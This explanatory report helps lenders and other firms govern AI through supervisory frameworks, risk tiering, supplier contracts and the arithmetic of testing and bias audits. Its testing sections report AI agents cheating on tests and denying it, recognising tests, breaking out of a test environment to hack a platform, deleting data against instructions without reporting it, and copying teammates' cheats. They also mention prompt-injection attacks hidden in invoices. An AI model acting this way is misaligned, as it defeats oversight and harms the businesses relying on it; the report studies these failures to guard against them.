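| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Whether the controls still work | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers most of the ten steps in more detail. According to the summary, a bank's record of permitted uses may also cover who can start the system and what would lead the bank to suspend it. The bank may monitor rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. If the manufacturer's agent paid 9,999 invoices correctly but sent the last payment, for $2 million, to a fraudster, an average would hide the problem.

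According to the OCC, a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", or how far the bank has handed decisions or actions over to the system. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. But the April guidance's definition of a model leaves out software that follows fixed rules, so a bank that used that definition alone to decide what to review could miss the riskier system.

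The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against it. Many probably will anyway, since they can learn from it what an examiner may look at. Schroeder (2026) observes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not binding.

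### State examiners and the questions they ask

If the example lender is not a national bank, or not a bank at all, a state regulator is more likely to examine it. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' umbrella group, released a guide to help examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms (CSBS, 2026). The guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026). Unlike the federal guidance of April, it covers generative AI (PYMNTS, 2026).

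Insurance regulators are working on something similar. Twelve states have been testing a set of AI questions for insurers since March 2026. Some used them in examinations they had already planned and others as a separate questionnaire, according to minutes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026). An insurer with a chat assistant could therefore be asked these questions before any rule requires it to have the answers.

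Federal examiners have been asking about AI for some time. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, describes questions from the OCC and the Federal Reserve about:

- where the bank uses AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening;
- whether a tool can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits;
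- whether the bank can shut a system down, and who has the authority to intervene;
- whether suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards;
- whether the bank could leave a supplier after a safety breach.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October examiners had added questions about Chinese-developed technology, the use of agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The regulators have not published these questions, and the sources in June said that examiners were mainly gathering information. Still, any business can practise answering them with little effort. A lender that has done the earlier steps can answer the question about Chinese-developed technology from its inventory and the one about agents from its record of permitted uses.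 If it needs a week to find out who can switch off the scoring model, it has a gap to fix before an examination.

A firm that wants a much longer list can use the Treasury's framework for financial services, published in February 2026, which has 230 control objectives. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Tiering exists largely to spare firms from working through every objective for every system, which for a lender with three AI systems would mean 690 entries, many of them about a tool that tidies up emails.

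### Placing three systems in tiers

Suppose the lender has two AI systems besides its scoring model. A drafting assistant helps staff write internal memos. A refund agent reads customers' complaints about late fees and pays refunds of up to $50 by itself. It cannot turn anyone down, and it passes everything else to a clerk. The lender might use the OCC's criteria and three tiers of its own to classify them as follows.

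| System | Technology | What a mistake does | What happens without a person | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Decision trees | Refuses a sound applicant or approves a reckless loan | Every approval and refusal | High |
| Refund agent | Language model linked to payment software | Pays a refund the customer was not due | Refunds up to $50 | Medium |
| Drafting assistant | Language model | Puts an error in a draft | Nothing; an employee checks and sends each memo | Low |

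The scoring model belongs in the high tier, even though it uses the oldest technology of the three. It makes about 200 wrong decisions a month, which take effect before anyone sees them, and the wrongful refusals are hard to trace. It needs full independent validation, regular comparison with repayment records, and a loan officer to re-decide a sample of cases.

The refund agent is in the medium tier only because of its limits. If it handles 200 complaints a day, it can wrongly pay out at most 200 × $50 = $10,000 a day. That could happen if customers found wording that always produced a refund and shared it online, so the lender should also cap the daily total, perhaps at $2,000. Both caps should be set in the payment software, where the language model cannot override them. The agent can't refuse a refund, so only the lender loses money from its errors. If the lender let it reject complaints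 or raised the $50 limit to $5,000, it would move to the high tier.

For the drafting assistant, an inventory entry, an owner and a rule against pasting in customers' details may be enough. But the risk tier depends on how the assistant is used, and staff can change that without changing the software. US law regulates how lenders explain refusals, so the lender would have to classify the assistant's use again if an employee started writing refusal letters with it.

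Opacity can still raise a system's risk tier. Morrison Foerster's list of relevant factors includes explainability, reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the effect on customers. If the lender were choosing between two scoring models for the same job, it would have reason to look more closely at the one whose workings it could not follow.

The weak point of tiering is that a business classifies its own systems. A manager who wants to launch next month benefits from a low tier, much as an employer in New York benefits from deciding that the hiring law does not cover its software. Someone other than the system's owner should therefore set the tier and check it again when the system's use changes.

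### Systems bought from a supplier

Several of these steps need information that only the provider has. A lender can add a bought model to its inventory without help, but it can't test an update it doesn't know about. The contract is the lender's main chance to get this information, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

The lender should ask for the provider's full test results instead of a summary, with separate figures for applicants like its own, because a model that performed well on homeowners in their forties may do worse on students. It should also ask for notice of updates, say 30 days, with access to both the old and new versions during that period. It could then run last month's 10,000 applications through both. If the decision changed for 300 applicants, a loan officer could read those files and judge which version had done better. The lender can make this comparison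 without knowing how either version reaches its decisions.

Audit rights let the lender, or an expert it hires, inspect the provider's records and controls. These rights are more useful when the contract specifies the records and who pays, because a general right to audit "on reasonable request" can lead to months of argument over what is reasonable. A lender should also try to secure prompt notice of incidents, access to logs, a list of subcontractors, and help switching providers. These terms cover what examiners reportedly ask about.

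Some problems remain whatever the contract contains. The supplier may have built its product on another company's language model and know little about how that model was trained. A small lender may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. And bank regulators said in their 2023 joint guidance on third-party relationships that using a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibilities.

Compensation is often limited too. According to American Banker's commentary, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the lender pays $120,000 a year for its scoring model, it could recover at most $120,000 under such a cap, or $50 for each of the year's 2,400 wrong decisions. A single default on a $5,000 loan could cost it the full $5,000. The lender should treat the contract mainly as a source of information and expect to bear most of the losses.

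### Evidence that it reduces losses

Nobody appears to have shown directly that model risk management reduces losses. Banks seldom publish their model errors, and a model that reviewers stopped before launch has no losses to count. The 2011 guidance also took effect at large US banks at about the same time as new capital rules and stress tests, so simply comparing losses before and after would not isolate its effect.

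The nearest evidence concerns risk management in general. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions, based on signs such as the chief risk officer's seniority and pay. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. This supports giving reviewers standing within the company, as the 2011 guidance did. But cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and make safer loans, so strong risk functions may explain only part of the difference.

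Review can fail when a bank gains from a model's errors. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks that used their own models to help set the capital they had to hold, so a lower estimate of risk meant a lower requirement. Although supervisors had to approve the models, the banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they had more to gain.

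JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss is the best-known case of a flawed model passing a bank's own review. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January the office exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the end of that month the bank switched to a new model for calculating it. The office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated.

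The bank's internal task force published its findings in January 2013. The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied figures by hand from one to another. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, the correct result was 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. This made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The task force thought the error had probably lowered the reported risk but could not say by how much.

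JPMorgan's separate model review group had approved this model. The group had required only limited testing against past results, and had come under pressure to finish quickly. The reviewers noticed that the manual process was "error prone", but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. Nobody checked whether the office had done so. The bank found the formula error only in May, after it had gone back to the old model.

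The model was only one cause of the loss. The traders had built very large positions and understated their losses, and the Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Managers who disregarded those warnings might well have disregarded a correct value-at-risk figure too. But the lower figure removed one reason to cut the positions when doing so would have been cheaper.

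The loss is stronger evidence against hurried model review than against careful review, because the bank's review fell well short of the 2011 guidance already in force. It is also a single case, famous because it was so expensive, and there is no comparable record of the faulty models that reviewers rejected. Still, the case shows that a company can have an independent review department and a signed approval and still use a model with a basic arithmetic error. The lender can guard against one part of this failure by giving every conditional approval an expiry date, so that its scoring model goes out of use unless someone confirms that the provider has met the condition.

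## What can testing before deployment establish?

A reviewer who cannot see inside a system has to judge it mainly by how it performs in tests. Businesses usually test in stages, starting with past cases and ending with a small share of live cases. A few hundred tests will usually find the common faults, but ruling out a rare one takes tens of thousands. Even then, the result holds only if the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use.

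### Five stages of testing

The provider normally runs the first test. Before training a model, it holds back part of its data, perhaps a fifth of past loans, and afterwards checks how well the model predicts their outcomes. A model that has only memorised its training cases will do badly. A good result shows that the model has learned a pattern that applies to new cases from the same source, but another lender's customers may be different.

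The lender can check that by running the model on its own past applications. It might learn that the model scores students poorly, or that it treats a blank box for other income as no income. The lender knows only whether the applicants it approved repaid, so a loan officer has to judge a sample of the refused applications by hand. An insurer could similarly test its system on 500 real customer questions, checking each answer against the policy.

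Past cases may include few people who were trying to defeat the system, so adversarial testers try to defeat it themselves. They might coax the insurer's assistant into promising cover that the policy excludes, or hide an instruction in an invoice telling the manufacturer's agent to pay a different account. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security startup, includes competitions in which outsiders attack AI models. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures depend on the attackers' skill, so they don't show how often ordinary customers would cause a failure.

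The next stage is to run the system silently on live cases, alongside the existing process, with no one acting on its output. This exposes problems that don't show up in a tidy file of old cases, such as data that arrives late or in the wrong format. It also produces a list of applications on which the model and the loan officers disagree, for someone to review. Agents are harder to run silently because each step depends on the result of the last one. The manufacturer could let its agent schedule payments in a copy of the payment system, but suppliers would not complain about any mistakes because no real payments would be made.

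In a limited release, the system makes real decisions about a small share of cases. The lender might choose 5% of applications at random, which is 500 a month. At the assumed error rate of 2%, the system would make 10 wrong decisions a month instead of 200. The lender can see how people respond to the system, including whether staff override it and whether applicants learn which answers raise their score. Over a year or two, it can also find out whether borrowers whom the old process would have refused repay their loans. But 500 cases a month are too few to reveal rare failures quickly, so the lender will still need to monitor the model after full release.

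### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If the system passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

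At a 2% error rate, the lender's model would make about 20 wrong decisions in 1,000 tests, so it would not pass them all. The rule is more useful for a specific, rarer failure, such as approving a loan in a stolen name. The table shows how many of these failures could still occur among the lender's 10,000 monthly applications after testing finds none.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
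|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.47% for 1,000 tests. Checking the results also takes time. If a loan officer needs ten minutes per file, 30,000 files take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

The tests also have to be independent. If the lender makes 1,000 test applications by changing the names and addresses on 50 real ones, it has run closer to 50 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 6% than 0.3%. The test cases have to resemble live ones too. If only 50 of the 1,000 applications come from students, then even if the system passes every test, its failure rate among students could be as high as 6%. If none come from students, the lender learns nothing about the failure rate among them.

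### Epic's sepsis model

The choice of test cases matters a great deal, as hospitals learned from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score crossed a threshold.

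In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of the university's own patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

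In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic did not miscalculate but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated their onset from the moment a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after treatment had begun. A lender could have the same problem if its provider counts a default as three missed payments in the first year, but the lender loses most of its money in the second.

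Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's original claims could therefore have seemed about right at one health system and badly wrong at another.

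The new version still produced many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, which doctors still have to find. It excluded them because Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available.

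Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, ran the second version silently for eleven weeks in 2024. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results in two ways. Using the highest score from each hospital stay gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Using the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but muting them for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tufts had not adjusted the model to its own patients, which would probably have improved all these figures. The silent run still let the hospitals learn about the false alerts before any doctor had to deal with them.

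### Language models and agents

A scoring model needs only one run per test case, but a language model needs more because its answers can vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. The results varied even though the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where the provider allowed it. Many models also did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, although most coped well with technical faults such as a tool failing to respond. The insurer should therefore ask each test question several times and in several wordings.

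An agent's average success rate can hide how unreliable it is. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had AI agents attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so a sales demonstration could easily make it look capable of nearly all of them.

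These results also show that failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Claude Opus 5 was dependable on nearly half of them. If every attempt had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed all 20 attempts on only about 0.03% of tasks. A business that repeats its tests can identify the tasks on which the agent is dependable and avoid using it for the others.

Repeating one case does not show how an agent handles different cases of the same kind. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) varied the records and details within each type of office task. One agent had a 78.7% success rate but handled all ten versions of only 40.6% of task types. The manufacturer would need to test its agent on many different invoices and run each one several times.

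Published scores may come from a single run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran tasks from an existing set of tests five times each. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, so a pass on any of the other 12 in a single run would have been partly luck.

How a business grades the result matters too. Li and colleagues checked the records the agent had left behind, because an agent can report success after changing the wrong record. They also found that performance varied widely between industries. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% in car insurance, and Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, came well behind GPT-5.4 on bookings. An insurer that chose a model by its retail score could therefore end up with one that fails most insurance tasks. The simulated customers in these tests were also cooperative and never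 changed their minds, so real customers may be harder to serve.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly across two years of model releases, even as accuracy rose considerably. They describe several agents that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. One of these, Replit's coding assistant, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Neither their study nor Li and colleagues' included the models released in November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be more reliable.

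A provider can also replace a model without telling its customers, which leaves them with test results for a system they no longer use. The lender can easily detect this by submitting the same 100 old applications every week. If any score changes, somebody has changed the model or the way it processes the data. The insurer has to look for a change in the rate of correct answers instead. If its assistant normally gets about 960 out of 1,000 test answers right, a fall to 900 would be hard to attribute to chance.

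### Models that recognise tests or cheat in them

More tests will not help much if a system behaves differently when tested, because the 3/*n* rule would then put a limit only on failures during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Their warning concerns safety tests of general-purpose models, and nobody appears to have measured how often a model detects a test of a routine task such as invoice processing. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by testing with real past invoices, including their odd amounts and bad scans, instead of neat ones with obviously fake supplier names. It can also compare the agent's test results with its results on live invoices during the silent run.

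Some models cheat to get a better score on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute checked whether models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to cheat. All five leading models it tested did, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute treats its figures as minimums because the AI model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

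Less dramatic cheating can inflate the scores that providers advertise. NIST has documented agents that solved test tasks by finding information they would not have had in real use. A buyer should ask whether anyone checked the records of the test runs for this, or only counted the correct answers.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

A small business can't run most of these tests on every model it might buy, but it can use published results. Besides running competitions, Gray Swan tracks how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and in December 2026 its tracker had results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another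 team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that large is a good reason for the manufacturer to prefer one model to another. The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them.

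Small gaps between models' cheating rates mean much less, and the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% should not decide a purchase. With 25 scenarios and five repeats of each, a model has at least 125 runs. Even a model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could have a true cheating rate of up to 3/125, or 2.4%. Repeats of one scenario tend to turn out alike, so the real uncertainty is greater. If all five repeats always gave the same result, the test would amount to 25 independent cases and the bound would be 12%.

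The cheating score also leaves out much of what a business needs to know. It covers the model but not the instructions, software and permissions that the business or its supplier adds, and a company that buys a finished product may not know which model it contains. The score also doesn't measure honest mistakes, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* covers a wider range of failures, using 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents that the site collected and an AI model sorted by type. Only 6% involved this kind of cheating, while 17% involved destructive actions and 43% involved agents that did more than their users had asked. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

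The score may also be too optimistic for businesses that use several agents together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". If the manufacturer's agents share a record of past work, it should test them as a group and remove from the record any cheating it finds.

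### Using the results

Choosing between two systems takes much less work than proving that either is safe. As with two versions of one model, a loan officer needs to read only the files on which the two systems disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 1,000 past applications, and the first is right in 30 of those and the second in 10. The lender can then be fairly confident that the first is better, because two equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than once in 400 tries. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

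Common faults also take relatively few tests to find. A fault that affects one case in 100 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent tests, although someone still has to notice it.

The business should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who hoped for 95% accuracy may decide that 91% is good enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure in advance and reporting the measures separately, because a good average can hide a serious weakness. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review.

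Limiting the damage from rare and expensive failures is usually more practical than continuing to test for them. The lender would need about 30,000 clean tests to show that its refund agent makes a particular mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000. The $2,000 daily cap on refunds takes far less time to set up, and it also limits the loss from mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

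## How does changing one fact show what drives a decision?

Ordinary tests measure how often a system is wrong, but a lender can use counterfactual tests to find out which facts its system responds to. Suppose the lender submits an application listing an income of $40,000, then resubmits it with $45,000, and the score rises by 30 points. If the model always gives the same score for the same facts, the extra income must have caused the rise, because nothing else differed. The lender can learn this without seeing inside the model or knowing which score was right.

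### How to run the test

The tester starts with a real loan application, preferably one that scored near the cut-off, because an applicant who scored 900 will probably get the loan whichever single fact changes. The tester copies the application, changes one fact, submits both versions and compares the scores as well as the decisions. One pair shows only how the model treats one applicant, so the tester repeats the change on hundreds of applications.

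The expected result depends on which fact is changed. Changing a name should not affect the output, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls this check an invariance test. Changing other facts should move the output in a known direction. For example, a higher income should not lower a credit score if everything else stays the same. Checking this is a directional expectation test. If a model fails it, the cause may be a simple fault, such as software that reads "45,000" as 45.

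The tester can also search for the point where the decision flips. If the model refuses an applicant with an income of $30,000 but would approve the same application at $50,000, the tester tries $40,000, then $35,000 or $45,000, halving the range each time. Five runs narrow the range to $625. This assumes the decision flips only once within the range, but it may flip more than once if the model is built from hundreds of small decision trees. The same search can produce a counterfactual explanation, which tells a refused applicant what would have changed the decision.

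### Counting the flips

Suppose the lender is considering a language model that reads whole applications, including the applicant's name. The lender submits each of 1,000 past applications twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B.

| | Approved with the group B name | Refused with the group B name |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with the group A name** | 600 | 40 |
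| **Refused with the group A name** | 15 | 345 |

The decision flips in 55 of the 1,000 pairs, a flip rate of 5.5%. In 40 of those pairs, the model rejects only the application with the group B name, and in the other 15 it rejects only the one with the group A name. It approves 640 applications with group A names and 615 with group B names, so the net effect is 25 fewer approvals for group B names, or 2.5 percentage points.

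McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, helps the lender judge whether a split of 40 to 15 could easily be luck. It uses only the 55 pairs with different decisions. If names had no systematic effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the lender would expect 27 or 28 in each direction. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

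(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 = 11.4

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about once in 20 times, and a value of 11.4 or more about once in 1,000. The lender can therefore be fairly confident that the model favours group A names.

The lender has to judge separately whether the effect is large enough to matter. If 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants had group B names, a gap of 2.5 percentage points would mean about 50 extra refusals a month. The true number would be lower if the lender had tested only borderline cases.

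A net effect of zero can also hide a problem. If 30 decisions flipped each way, McNemar's statistic would be zero, but 60 applications would still have had different outcomes under different names. A language model's answers vary, so some of those flips would have happened even if the names had stayed the same. The lender can measure this variation by submitting identical applications twice. If 4% of those decisions flip, most of a 5.5% flip rate is noise, although noise would not explain a split of 40 to 15.

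Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentFairBench* how they got this comparison wrong in an early draft. They compared the spread of scores across six groups of names with the difference between two runs of the same case. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random draws are, on average, about 2.25 times as far apart as two random draws, so most of the apparent disparity came from having six groups.

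### Tests of commercial language software

Ribeiro and colleagues made paired tests part of CheckList, a procedure for testing language software from the outside. In 2019 and 2020 they applied it to services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed Google's rating 20.8% of the time, and swapping people's names changed it 15.1% of the time. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made Google's rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of tests. Current models are much more capable, so these rates are out of date, but businesses were already paying for the products tested.

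Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the services. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, about half of them paired, and found many bugs it hadn't known about, even though it had already tested the service extensively.

A controlled study gives firmer evidence, but for working through a systematic list rather than for paired tests. Eighteen people with experience of language software had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those working unaided found an average of 2.2 serious bugs. Those with a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation, found 5.5, and those who also had a tool for generating examples found 6.2. The researchers asked everyone to write only simple tests of single cases, but a lender could use such a list with any kind of test.

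### Résumé audits of language models

Social scientists have long sent employers matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many regard such audits as a gold standard for detecting discrimination. Researchers have run many of these audits on language models, and the results seem to contradict one another.

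Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applicants, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name in every pair. GPT-3.5, from 2023, behaved much like the lender's hypothetical model. Its decision flipped in 5.8% of pairs, 953 times in favour of the White name and 443 times in favour of the Black one, for a net effect of 2.12 percentage points. With so many pairs, McNemar's statistic is about 186. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points.

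Realistic details can bring back a bias that simple tests miss. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found little or no bias when the prompt was short. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, as a real employer might. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

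Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear bias in five current models. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 comparisons between groups that they had planned in advance was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. By contrast, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a bias in favour of men. Five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

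Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers changed and what they asked for. Keita and colleagues changed the pronouns and descriptions as well as the name, with words such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. When they gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert. They also asked the models to estimate a salary, whereas Gao and colleagues asked whether to call the applicant. A model could recommend women for interviews more often and still give them lower salary estimates, perhaps because women earn less in much of its training text.

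The form of the question can create a bias. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had nine open-weight models compare pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, they overwhelmingly chose the résumé listed first, and the results produced a selection ratio of 0.39, below regulators' 0.8 threshold. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the apparent bias vanished. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did.

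Models may also recognise an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of a task that ranked identical applications under different names, the models called it a fairness test 89% of the time without prompting. The rate fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. A lender that submits two identical applications in one request may therefore learn little about how the model treats ordinary applicants. It should submit them separately, with the instructions and settings it uses for real cases.

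A business also cannot rely on the model's stated reasons instead of running the paired test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged either. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar gap between what a model said and what it did, in a simulated replay of a cyberattack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, though when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

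A yes-or-no test can miss subtler effects in systems that write text for people to read. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely stable but the evaluative language shifted slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. An employer that checked only average scores could overlook this shift.

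### Objections to changing one fact

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea that researchers can detect racial discrimination by changing race and holding everything else fixed. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), she argues that social meanings and practices make up racial categories, so no one could change a person's race and leave the person otherwise identical. She also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and condemns an action. On this view, no measured difference can establish discrimination without a moral account of what fair treatment would have been.

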